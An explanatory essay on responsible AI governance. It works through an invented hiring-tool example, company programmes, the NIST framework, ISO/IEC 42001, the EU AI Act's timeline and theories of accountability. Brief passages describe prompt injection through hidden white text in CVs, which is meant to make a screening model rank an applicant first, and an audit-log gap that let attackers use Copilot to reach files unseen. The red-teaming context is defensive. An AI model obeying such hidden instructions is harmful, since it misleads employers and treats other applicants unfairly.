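# Responsible AI frameworks: verification during development and deployment, and accountability after the fact

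## What responsible AI programmes promise

A responsible AI programme is the set of principles, procedures, tools and staff an organisation uses to try to keep its AI systems safe, fair and lawful. Microsoft and Google run large programmes and publish yearly reports on them. Banks run theirs under the oversight of financial regulators, and many public bodies run them for the systems they buy. Most programmes include written principles, an assessment of whom a system might affect and how, tests of the data and the model, documentation, a review before release, monitoring after release, and a procedure for handling incidents.

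Organisations with responsible AI programmes promise to check their AI systems during development and use, and to hold someone accountable for the harm those systems do. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) describes Google's governance as running "from initial research and model development to post-launch monitoring and remediation". Microsoft states its accountability principle in one line: "People should be accountable for AI systems." AI researchers and regulators disagree about whether checking and accountability are separate functions, and about whether either one changes the systems that reach the public.

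Most components of responsible AI programmes are older than the programmes themselves. Security engineers were reviewing designs, modelling threats, attacking their own software and rehearsing for breaches long before anyone did the same for fairness. In *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, Galinkin (2022) proposed applying those methods to AI. He argued that security engineers accept that some failures will get through, and so divide their effort among mitigation, detection and response. Google's *Responsible AI* dates the company's AI principles to 2018 and its yearly reports to 2019. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company commissioned a human rights impact assessment of AI in 2018, wrote the first version of its internal Responsible AI Standard in 2019, updated it in 2022 and has now rebuilt it. Public frameworks came later.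 The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary risk framework in January 2023, and the international standards bodies published a management standard for AI that December.

### Some terms, and an example

In an invented but ordinary case, a software company builds a tool that takes in a CV and a job description and returns a score from 0 to 100. A hospital group buys the tool, runs it on the 4,000 applications it receives each year for nursing-assistant jobs, and interviews the 800 applicants with the highest scores. The software company is the developer because it builds the system, and the hospital group is the deployer because it puts the system to use. The applicants had no say in whether the tool was built or used, and may never learn that software scored them.

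Verification means checking, with evidence, that a system or the process of building it meets stated requirements. For example, if the developer requires that women reach the top fifth of scores at no less than 0.8 times the rate of men, an engineer can verify this by running test CVs through the tool and computing the ratio. Validation means checking that the system also does the job people want done in the setting where it will be used. The screening tool could meet every written requirement and still favour applicants who write fluent CVs over applicants who would look after patients well. To find that out, somebody has to compare scores with later performance on the wards.

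An audit is a structured examination of a system or an organisation against set criteria, by insiders or outsiders. A system is auditable if it and its records make such an examination possible. If the hospital deletes its scores every night, no auditor can later establish how the tool treated anyone.

Accountability means that someone must explain their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is narrower. It is a legal duty to pay for harm, either because the payer failed to take reasonable care (negligence) or regardless of how much care they took (strict liability). The hospital's head of recruitment may be accountable to a board that can dismiss her, even if she owes applicants no compensation.

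Official usage is looser than this. The executive summary of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists "accountable and transparent" among the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, next to reliability and security, as if engineers could build accountability in. Microsoft's principle assigns accountability to people, which fits the ordinary meaning better because nobody can dismiss, fine or shame a scoring tool.

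### The screening tool goes through a programme

The process usually starts with a form on which the developer's product manager writes down what the tool is for, who will use it and whom it will score. A reviewer then sorts the project by risk. The company's principles matter mainly at this point, because they supply the questions. A company committed to fairness, for example, has to ask who might lose out. At Microsoft, employees answer a short set of factual questions, and software uses the answers to identify which requirements apply to the project. Projects also go to the company's Sensitive Uses team if they involve a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, a risk of significant physical or psychological injury, or a threat to human rights. A tool that decides who gets a job interview would presumably meet the first of these criteria. The reviewer records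 the risk classification with reasons, and can stop the project before anyone has spent much on it. Microsoft also has a category of restricted uses, and its staff may not deploy another company's AI application for any of them.

The next step is an impact assessment, in which the product team lists intended uses and foreseeable misuses, preferably with help from a lawyer and someone who has hired nursing assistants. For the screening tool, they might note that it could give lower scores to people with career gaps, which mothers have more often than fathers, or that busy recruiters could treat the score as the decision. *Toward AI Accountability* (2023), a policy memo by fourteen Carnegie Mellon University staff, calls for involving the widest possible set of stakeholders in the design and evaluation of AI systems, which here would include applicants. The team then gives each risk an owner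 and a planned remedy. When Microsoft deploys an outside application, its teams must also write down the remaining risk and their reasons for proceeding. If no one is willing to sign that statement, the project should stop. If something later went wrong, an investigator would want to read it first.

The engineers then check the training CVs for missing job types, countries or groups of applicants, and test the model. Say they give the tool 1,000 CVs from women and 1,000 from men with matching qualifications, and it places 170 of the women and 230 of the men in the top 400. The rates are 17% and 23%, a ratio of 0.74, so the tool fails to meet the developer's minimum of 0.8. The engineers discover that the model rewards uninterrupted employment, remove that feature, retrain the model and test it again. This time the top 400 includes 190 women and 210 men, and the tool passes with a ratio of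 0.90. The engineers record the results in a test report tied to a version number, and the head of engineering can hold back a version that fails.

Someone other than the engineers should repeat the test, because a team that adjusts a model until it passes learns less and less from each pass. Google (2024) separates "development" evaluations from "assurance" evaluations, which are run at different points in a model's life. For the screening tool, the engineers' own runs would be development evaluations, and a run on fresh CVs by people who did not build the tool would be an assurance evaluation. Companies also employ red teams, staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft's AI red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, and Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists over 350 exercises completed by one of the company's content teams. A red team working on the screening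 tool would try a CV with hidden white text telling the model to rank the applicant first.

Documentation puts all this in a form the hospital can use. The product team writes a short card giving the tool's purpose, known limits and test results, and a lawyer reads it. Microsoft has published 20 such cards for applications and platforms since January 2026. On the screening tool's card, the developer might disclose that it tested the tool only on English-language CVs for nursing-assistant jobs. A reviewer can refuse to consider a release without a card.

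At the release review, the whole file goes to people with formal power to block the release. At Google, a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind approves model releases, while applications go through central risk reviews and their own forums. Microsoft's reviewers handled nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, along with more than 450 sensitive uses. They can also approve a release in stages. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, went to an early-access group in March 2026 and became generally available in June. For the screening tool, the committee might approve release on condition that a recruiter reads every CV that scores within five points of the cut-off. Its minutes record the decision and the condition.

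The hospital then makes its own release decision. This year Microsoft added the first rules to its standard that cover its own role as a deployer. Its teams must study the original developer's documentation, assess the risks of their use, enter the application in an internal register and plan for incidents. The hospital's head of recruitment would do much the same, and she can decide not to switch the tool on.

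Monitoring means continuing to check the tool's behaviour after release. Google does this with automated systems, human reviewers, user feedback and usage logs. At the hospital, an analyst logs every score and each month computes the ratio of the women's shortlisting rate to the men's. Suppose that in June the hospital also starts using the tool for porters, a job for which the developer never tested it. Of 300 women who apply, 44 reach the shortlist; of 500 men, 116 do. The ratio is 0.63. The analyst reports this to the head of recruitment, who can suspend the tool, and to the developer, who can withdraw that version.

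Incident handling covers problems that monitoring misses or catches late. When a rejected applicant for a porter's job complains, someone has to work out which version of the system scored her, what score she got and who acted on it. The organisation might then fix the system, review past applications, apologise or pay compensation. Microsoft has written response playbooks for 13 topics. It also takes reports through its Security Response Center, though a security team is an odd place to complain about a job application. The center received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The most frequent subjects were malicious use, weapons of mass destruction and command injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to a system.

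It is also unsettled which organisation should take the lead. In May 2026 NIST brought more than 400 people together to discuss AI incidents, and in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) the agency named the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do. ("SI" stands for super intelligence. As Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports, a presidential order of September 2026 told US agencies to use the term in place of "AI".)

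Banks have less freedom to choose the parts of their programmes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has written a framework for its examiners that covers testing, performance monitoring, documentation and auditability, and internal audit with "independent challenge" (OCC, 2026). Independent challenge means that someone outside the project has the standing to dispute its conclusions. The screening tool's developer has no such supervisor and could leave that role unfilled.

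### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Organisations can borrow the outline of a programme from the framework that NIST wrote after Congress directed it to in a 2020 statute. The framework divides the work into four functions. Governing means setting policies and assigning responsibility. Mapping means establishing what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measuring means testing and tracking those risks, and managing means acting on them. Governing applies throughout, while the other three apply to particular systems at particular stages. For the hospital, governing includes deciding who may switch the screening tool off, and mapping would have identified its use for porters as new. Calculating the monthly ratio is part of measuring, and suspending the tool is part of managing.

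The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it, but it has influenced how companies arrange their own programmes. Google (2025) used the four functions as headings, and Microsoft organises its work by them and adds release review as a separate step. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page lists a supplement on generative AI from July 2024 and a concept note on critical infrastructure from April 2026. The core text is under revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Version 1.0 includes fairness, "with harmful biases managed", among the traits of trustworthy AI, and this trait matters most to the people scored by a screening tool. It is unclear how much of the text around it will survive the revision.

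The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, similar to the quality management systems used in factories. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign roles, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, keep records, audit itself, have senior management review the results, and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. An outside certification body can then audit the organisation and certify it if it meets the requirements.

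The certificate covers the management system. If the hospital's buyers see one on the developer's website, they learn that the developer has a procedure for assessing the effects of its products and that an auditor found it in working order. The certificate does not show that the ratio was 0.90 for nursing assistants or that nobody computed one for porters.

### Process and outcome

A developer can promise a process, such as testing every version for unequal shortlisting, or an outcome, such as women reaching the shortlist at at least 0.8 times the rate of men. An outsider can check the first promise by reading the developer's files, but checking the second requires measuring what happens to applicants.

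The companies' reports mostly cover activities. Microsoft counts reviews held, playbooks written and staff trained (99% of employees have completed the latest conduct course, which covers responsible AI), and Google counts exercises. Both also report some results, mostly from tests. Google states that its Gemini 3 model improved at resisting prompt injection, and Microsoft that its filters blocked all sexualised content involving children in a review of more than 2,000 images from one of its image generators. These results describe how a model behaved for its testers and do not directly measure what happens to the people on whom customers use it.

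Companies have decent reasons for not guaranteeing outcomes. The developer of the screening tool cannot control whether the hospital uses it for porters. Microsoft also points out that modern AI systems are probabilistic, which makes comprehensive and consistent testing hard. A company that guaranteed outcomes would be guaranteeing something it cannot fully observe. The weakness of promising a process is that the developer can keep the promise fully while the tool treats the June applicants badly.

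The Carnegie Mellon memo identified the opposite fault in American law. It argued that existing rules were "focused on outcomes without adequate consideration of processes", and so gave businesses no clear procedure to follow and left some of them room to exploit the ambiguity. It recommended that regulators examine both the development process and the product, ideally by separate mechanisms. That seems right for the screening tool, which can have a good file and a bad ratio. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes organisations' progress towards working programmes as uneven and slower than the spread of AI itself.

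### Before and after which event?

People often say that checking happens before and accountability after, without saying before or after what. The event could be the system's release or the harm it does, which are months apart in the hospital's case. The developer releases the tool on 1 March. The hospital switches it on in April and extends it to porters in June, when it starts to reject women it should have shortlisted. The analyst computes the ratio of 0.63 in the first week of July, and the complaint arrives in September.

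The analyst's work comes after release, but whether it comes before or after the harm depends on the applicant. If the head of recruitment suspends the tool, anyone who applies in August gets a fair reading. For the women who applied in June, the work comes too late to prevent anything, though it may be the only reason they ever find out. Wherever a system makes many small decisions one after another, monitoring can come too late for some people and still protect others. Where the first serious failure could be a disaster, monitoring may come too late to protect anyone, so developers have to rely far more on checks before release.

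Microsoft describes a case that arose after a product's release but before any known harm. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use its Copilot assistant to reach files without leaving a trace in the customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records kept elsewhere, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the gap or that any customer had been harmed, and repaired the log. If verification ends at release, this investigation counts as accountability, but if accountability starts only when someone is harmed, it counts as verification, since Microsoft knew of no harm.

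The companies count monitoring as part of checking. Google calls responsible deployment "not a single event", and Microsoft describes a move away from assessments at a single point in time. The Carnegie Mellon drafters meant after the harm, not after deployment, when they complained that self-regulation "tends to address harms after they are realized". The terms that lawyers and economists prefer, *ex ante* (before the event) and *ex post* (after it), also depend on which event is meant. A duty to monitor a product already on sale counts as *ex ante* in writing on liability, where the event is normally the injury, but as *ex post* in product regulation, including much of the debate over the EU AI Act, where the event is normally the product's arrival on the market.

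## The view that checking and accountability are separate stages

Some researchers treat checking and accountability as separate stages, before and after an AI system's release. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser et al., 2025) calls the first stage auditability (*ex ante*) and the second accountability (*post hoc*). In the first stage, an organisation shows that a system meets the rules. In the second, it monitors the system in use and answers for what happens. The paper was written with the EU AI Act in mind and focuses on uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring.

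### From conditions of use to a second audit

Their sequence starts with a description of the conditions in which the system should work, which they call the operational design domain, a term borrowed from self-driving cars. A car maker might limit automated driving to motorways in dry weather. For the screening tool, the description would cover the country, the language, the jobs, the people who read the scores and the applicable law. The developer would presumably specify English-language CVs for nursing-assistant jobs. Every later step depends on this description, because a test result holds only for the conditions of the test. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also want the system to detect when an input looks unlike its training data, and then warn the user or withhold its answer. A tool with that feature might have stopped at the first porter's CV in June.

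The authors next ask for accurate and complete data, and insist that a system making decisions at a given time should learn only from data available at that time. Suppose the developer trains the tool on past employees' files, which include the number of sick days each person took in their first year. That number may strongly predict who stayed in the job, but it doesn't exist yet for applicants. The tool would do very well in tests on old files and much worse on the hospital's real applicants in April.

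The auditors then check the system against the law of its sector, general AI rules and the product's own specifications. For the screening tool, these would be employment law, the AI Act and the developer's minimum ratio of 0.8. Auditors also need an explanation of why the tool scores people as it does, and the paper notes that an explanation fit for an engineer may be no use to a regulator or a member of the public. Almost no ready-made metrics exist for these checks. An EU expert group published a general self-assessment checklist in 2020, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues want a separate list for each kind of high-risk use.

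The stage before release ends with certification, by which the authors mean an official statement that the system meets ethical, safety and performance requirements. Such a statement would go well beyond an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers only the developer's management system. The authors admit that few people have studied how to certify AI systems, because standards bodies were still drafting the standards a certifier would apply.

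After release, the organisation compares the system's behaviour in use with its behaviour in tests. If monitoring reveals a problem, the authors prescribe that the organisation first analyse the incident and limit the damage, then put the redesigned system through a new audit. The analysis may show that the organisation has to change the conditions of use or collect better data. At the hospital, the ratio of 0.63 for porters would trigger these steps. The developer might discover that porters' CVs rarely list the certificates the tool relies on. It could then collect a few thousand of these CVs, retrain the model, add porters to the conditions of use and audit the new version before the hospital switches it back on.

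### Why keep them apart

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues spend more time on the order of the stages than on the reasons for having two, but the reasons are good.

Auditors examine how a system behaves across a range of cases before release, while investigators handling a complaint examine what happened to one person. Evidence gathered for one purpose is nearly useless for the other. For example, a test on 2,000 CVs yields a rate, which cannot explain why a particular woman missed the porters' shortlist. Her file, with the version number, her score and the recruiter's note, may explain her case completely without providing any information about the rate.

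Checking and accountability also call for different people. Engineers know enough to test the tool, but they are not well suited to judge whether they tested it carefully enough. An auditor who approved the tool has a motive to conclude, after it fails, that nobody could have foreseen the failure. American aviation separates the two jobs largely for this reason. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes.

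The two stages also call for different remedies. Retraining the tool and compensating the women it rejected in June address separate problems, so neither can replace the other. A company that treats the stages as one can offer the wrong remedy, and it has a financial reason to update the tool when it owes compensation, because an update usually costs less.

Treating the stages as separate also prevents a developer from answering every complaint by producing its audit certificate. The authors write that accountability "goes beyond initial compliance". Auditors can apply only the criteria that somebody thought of beforehand. The screening tool might pass every test for unequal treatment of women and men but still give low scores to people whose CVs mention a disability, because no one had included disability in the criteria. A court or a board reviewing the case later can decide that the criteria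 were chosen carelessly.

The audit should come first because an investigator who asks whether a system performed as designed needs a record of the design. Without the developer's description of the conditions of use, the hospital and the developer could argue indefinitely about whether those conditions included porters.

### The same order in EU law

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, follows the pattern of product-safety law, in which a manufacturer shows that a product conforms to the rules, sells it, and monitors it afterwards. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring (CV-sorting software, for example), credit scoring, exam marking and border control. Annex I covers AI that serves as a safety component in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

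Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues match their stages to the Act's chapters. Assuming the hospital group is in an EU country, the duties for a hiring tool match the stages roughly as follows.

| Duty on the developer | Place in the sequence | Start date for hiring tools |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Conditions of use, then throughout | 2 December 2027 |
| Data quality and governance (Article 10) | Design | 2 December 2027 |
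| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Design and audit | 2 December 2027 |
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Built in before release, read afterwards | 2 December 2027 |
| Information for the deployer (Article 13) | Release | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Designed before release, exercised in use | 2 December 2027 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Testing | 2 December 2027 |
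| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Audit and certification | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Monitoring | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | Incident analysis | 2 August 2026, on paper |

Conformity assessment, the procedure by which a developer shows that a product meets legal requirements before selling it, takes the place of certification but is weaker than the official statement the authors describe. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* web page, developers of hiring tools follow a procedure of "internal control", with no outside body involved. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor, and then mainly where the developer has not fully applied official standards. Under Annex VI, which INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure* reproduces, the developer declares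 "on its sole responsibility" that the system satisfies the Act. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to hiring tools, but until it does, the developer of the screening tool can lawfully audit its own product.

The duties also apply more to selling a system than to building it. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system reaches the market, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The developer still has to plan ahead, because it cannot document its training data afterwards if it kept no notes.

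After the sale, the European Union's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024) requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from the organisations using it. *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires them to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it.

Almost none of this binds the developer of a hiring tool in December 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the three sections of the Act that define which systems are high-risk and set the requirements for them and the obligations of developers and deployers. These sections now start to apply on 2 December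 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its provisions on penalties since August 2025.

EU legislators gave practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards, the guidance and the national authorities were all late. The standards matter because a developer who follows an official one can presume that its system complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Their first standard under the Act, published in October 2026, covers quality management in organisations that supply AI. The standards for data, accuracy and human oversight are still in draft.

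Member states had until August 2025 to name the bodies that would supervise the market under the AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in the summer of 2026 that only a limited number, including Ireland and Italy, had told the Commission whom to contact. The Commission had released draft guidance in September 2025 on reporting serious incidents, but had not yet finished it.

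Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. She objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment postponed those requirements without fixing them. Her description of the delay seems right whatever one thinks of the requirements, since they are to apply unchanged 16 months later.

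The articles on conformity assessment, monitoring and incident reports lie outside the three postponed sections, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, they govern high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists monitoring and incident reporting as already in force for some of the products in Annex I. That is hard to reconcile with Article 111 of the amended Act. Under that article, if a high-risk system is sold before the postponed sections start to apply, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. On the more natural reading, the developer that released the screening tool in March 2026 does not have to prepare a monitoring plan or file incident reports under the Act.

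One change took effect at once, and it helps anyone who wants to check a tool voluntarily. Developers and deployers may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, if they strictly need it to detect and correct bias and they follow a list of safeguards. The hospital's analyst could use this permission to compute shortlisting rates by ethnic group as well as by sex. The European Union added that the permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

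The postponement gives some support to the view that the two stages are separate. Checking before release cannot proceed without agreed criteria and trained assessors. Accountability for discrimination in hiring rests on older laws, which apply whether or not the standards bodies have finished their work. A woman whom the hospital rejected in June 2026 can complain under those laws today, even though the AI Act does not yet require the developer to have tested the tool.

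### What the release date divides

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues do not consistently follow their own division between checking and accountability. They define a responsible AI system as one that "ensures auditability and accountability during its design, development and use", which would be impossible if accountability began only after release. Accountability, including openness to audit, is also the seventh of the requirements they adopt for trustworthy AI, which they list long before they discuss deployment.

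A charitable reader could say that designers only prepare for accountability. They build in logs, name an owner for each risk and keep the minutes, so that someone can answer questions later. This rescues part of the definition, because a log is worthless as an answer until somebody asks. It fits less well with what happens at the release review, where a committee questions the head of engineering about the test report and can send her away without approval. She is explaining her conduct to people who can judge it and impose a consequence, and no applicant has yet sent in a CV. (Some writers conclude that accountability proper begins before release.)

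The paper places monitoring under accountability, but monitoring can continue verification after release without holding anyone to account. An analyst who computes a ratio every month is doing what the engineers did before release, with real applicants in place of test CVs. If she files the result and nobody has to respond to it, the hospital has checked the tool but held no one to account. The European Union's AI Act also treats monitoring as continued verification, requiring monitoring that lets developers "evaluate the continuous compliance" of their systems with the requirements that applied before the sale.

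Other duties in the Act serve both checking and accountability. When the European Commission opened its consultation on draft guidance for serious incidents (*AI Act*, 2025), it listed early detection of risks and accountability among the purposes of reporting. Conformity assessment is mostly checking, but it ends with the developer taking sole responsibility for a declaration, so it is clear in advance who must answer if the declaration is false. The amending law also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises certain systems. Its officials can demand explanations, inspect premises and impose fines for breaking the rules, even if no one has been injured.

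The four reasons for separation still hold. Whether a tool works within its limits and who must answer for it are different questions, each with its own evidence and remedies. But organisations ask both questions before and after release. The release date separates test data from data on real use, a distinction that is useful for other reasons.

### What a clean run of tests can establish

Even a thorough audit before release leaves room for many failures. Suppose the developer tests the screening tool on 3,000 CVs, counts as a failure any score more than 20 points away from the score a panel of experienced recruiters would give, and finds no failures. How often might the tool still fail in use?

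Call the true failure rate *p*. The chance that a single test passes is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 3,000 independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^3000. The usual 95% standard looks for the rate at which a clean run this long would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives 3,000 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The same steps with *n* tests give 3/*n*, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three.

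The 0.1% is an upper limit. The tool's failure rate may well be lower, but the tests cannot show whether it is. At a rate of 0.1%, about four of the hospital's 4,000 applications a year would get badly wrong scores. Many employers would accept that, since human recruiters make mistakes too. A million uses would produce about 1,000 such scores. To lower the limit to one failure in a million uses, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

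The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the engineers produced their 3,000 CVs by changing names and dates in 30 templates, they may have learned little more than they would have from 30 tests, and the limit for *n* = 30 is close to 10%.

An even larger assumption is that the test CVs resemble the ones the tool will process. The 3,000 tests on nursing assistants put no limit on the failure rate for porters. Applicants also change their behaviour once they know that software reads their CVs. Some will hide instructions in white text and many will have a chatbot write the whole CV, so the CVs of 2027 may differ from those in the test set even for the same job. Red teams can look for such cases, and they find failures faster than random testing does. But they choose hard cases on purpose, so their results do not measure how often the tool will fail in ordinary use.

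Tests in realistic conditions would help, and the Act provides for them. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point to regulatory sandboxes, in which developers try out high-risk systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. Each member state must open at least one sandbox by August 2027.

Fairness tests also have limits, because they compare groups. The retrained screening tool passed with a ratio of 0.90 on 1,000 CVs from each sex. If the test CVs were independent draws from a larger pool, the 95% interval around that ratio runs from about 0.76 to 1.08, which includes the developer's minimum of 0.8. A tool whose true ratio is below the minimum could therefore pass, and the developer would need a larger sample to rule that out.

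### Auditing again

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues can reply that their sequence is a loop, so release tests need not catch everything if the organisation detects failures in use, redesigns the system and audits it again. This is a strong reply because use supplies evidence on a scale that no testing budget can match. If a tool processed a million real applications without a failure, and every failure would have come to light, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at three in a million.

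That second condition is the weak point. A hospital notices when it hires someone unsuitable, but it never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done, and they seldom learn that software scored them. If the tool fails once in 1,000 uses and one failure in ten is noticed, the first report arrives, on average, after 10,000 applications, by which time ten people have received a badly wrong score. The hospital group, with 4,000 applications a year, would wait about two and a half years for that report. A developer that pooled reports from 250 customers of that size would have it within four days. This is a strong argument for Article 72, which makes the developer responsible for monitoring and has it draw on data from the organisations that use its product.

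An analyst can detect unequal treatment of groups sooner, because they can look for it without waiting for complaints, but a reliable estimate still takes time. The hospital's June figures for porters, which gave the ratio of 0.63, are consistent with a true ratio between about 0.46 and 0.87. They show fairly clearly that the tool favours men, but equally clear proof that the ratio was below 0.8 would require nearly twice as much data. Collecting it would take most of another month, during which the tool would go on rejecting women. The head of recruitment would do better to suspend the tool on weaker evidence and apologise if the suspicion proves wrong.

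A second audit also begins with incomplete evidence, because retraining produces a different model and the 3,000 clean tests were run on the old one. If the engineers add porters' CVs to the test set and the new version passes, they have shown that they repaired the fault they knew about. Whether the loop makes the tool steadily safer depends on how many other faults remain, whether repairs introduce new ones, and how fast the applicants change. It probably does in a stable setting with few faults, but hiring is less stable than that.

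The law does not always require a new assessment when one is needed. According to the European Commission, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". If applicants change how they write their CVs, a hiring tool may get much worse without anyone having modified it, and only monitoring could reveal the problem. Systems that keep learning after release are exempt for changes that the developer specified at the first assessment. This is sensible, since otherwise every update would need a new assessment, but it means that a system can drift some way from the version the developer assessed. Because hiring tools are assessed through internal control, the people who missed a fault the first time may also approve its repair. The separatists argue for using different people, but this part of the Act has no such requirement.

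The amended Act even discourages redesign of tools already on the market. A developer may keep selling a system that was on the market before the high-risk rules start, including new copies, as long as its design stays the same. A significant change brings in all the duties, including conformity assessment. From December 2027, the developer of the screening tool could therefore keep selling the March 2026 version without assessing it, but might have to carry out a full assessment if it rebuilt the model to treat porters fairly. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities and has no end date for systems sold to private buyers.

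## The view that accountability begins before release

Some researchers argue that the people who build an AI system should answer for their work during development as well as after release, through tests, reviews and records. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019) gives an early and detailed version of this argument. Leslie wrote it for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, as guidance for public bodies planning AI projects.

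Leslie argues that a statistical model bears no moral responsibility for its output, so a person has to answer for it, just as an employer can ask a human recruiter to justify a rejection. Choosing that person is hard, because data buyers, engineers, policy staff, managers and users all contribute to the result. Leslie concludes that accountability needs both "answerability" and "auditability". Answerability means an unbroken chain of people, from the first design to the final decision, who can justify their part in plain language. Auditability means that they keep records good enough for someone else to check their account. Leslie makes auditability part of accountability at every stage, whereas Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues place auditability before release and accountability after it.

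### Anticipatory and remedial accountability

Leslie calls accountability during a system's design and development "anticipatory accountability" and accountability after deployment begins "remedial accountability." Anticipatory accountability would have required the screening tool's engineers to log who decided to remove the feature that rewarded uninterrupted employment, and why. The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI*, a later version of the guidance, uses a similar choice of features as its example. Remedial accountability would require the hospital to explain to a woman rejected in June how the tool scored her and why that was fair.

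He prioritizes anticipatory accountability, mainly because sound design prevents harm. He adds that openness about design lets people decide in advance whether to deal with a system and protects the project's reputation. He calls remedial accountability "a necessary fallback", but "no less important" for justifying decisions to the people they affect.

The argument from prevention is convincing. If the hospital compensates a woman in December for a job she should have got in June, she has still spent six months without it. The argument from choice is weaker, since someone who needs work will apply to the hospital however it reads CVs, and the project's reputation matters mostly to the organisation. But these are all reasons for checking early, and someone who thinks verification and accountability are separate stages could accept them all. To show that a check can itself hold someone to account,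 Leslie's side needs a definition of accountability that a check could meet. Many writers on AI borrow their definition from political science.

### What counts as accountability

Bovens (2007) wrote about the institutions of the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrow meaning. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a journalist, an audit office, a parliament or a court.

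Bovens insists on possible consequences because without them the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences need not be legal penalties; a veto can be enough, and so can having to give an account in front of television cameras. Someone other than the forum can impose them, so an ombudsman who can only publish findings still qualifies if parliament can then put pressure on a minister. Publishing information for anyone to read does not count as accountability, because no particular forum has to examine it. Giving orders does not count either, because although it is a form of control, it requires no explanation from anyone.

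Bovens breaks the definition into seven elements. Applied to the screening tool, they look like this:

| Element | Internal release review | Outside audit | Court case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and forum | Head of engineering; release committee | Developer; auditor | Hospital or developer; judge |
| Obligation | Company rules | Law, contract or the developer's own promise | Law |
| Explanation and justification | Test report, known limits, remaining risks | Files, code, interviews | Documents and testimony |
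| Conduct in question | Building and testing the tool | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Treatment of an applicant or a group |
| Questions | On anything in the file | Within the agreed scope | On matters relevant to the claim |
| Judgement | Approve, approve with conditions, refuse | Pass or fail on set criteria | Liable or not |
| Possible consequences | Blocked or delayed release | Depends on who sees the result | Compensation, court orders |

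The court case clearly counts as accountability. The release review also counts if the committee can really refuse, because Bovens lists vetoes among the consequences. The committee does not have to refuse often, since his definition requires only the possibility. But if it has approved every product for ten years and the engineers expect it to approve the next one, that possibility is mostly formal.

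Outside audits are harder to classify. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) discusses a 2020 audit by Wilson and colleagues of pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates for employers. Before delivering a model, pymetrics tested it against the American four-fifths rule, under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The auditors examined whether the company had implemented the test correctly, whether it had misused demographic data in training, and whether an attacker, a careless employee or a mistaken assumption about the data could let an unfair model through. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, with some qualifications. Under their agreement, the company would have had 30 days to address any bad findings before the auditors published them.

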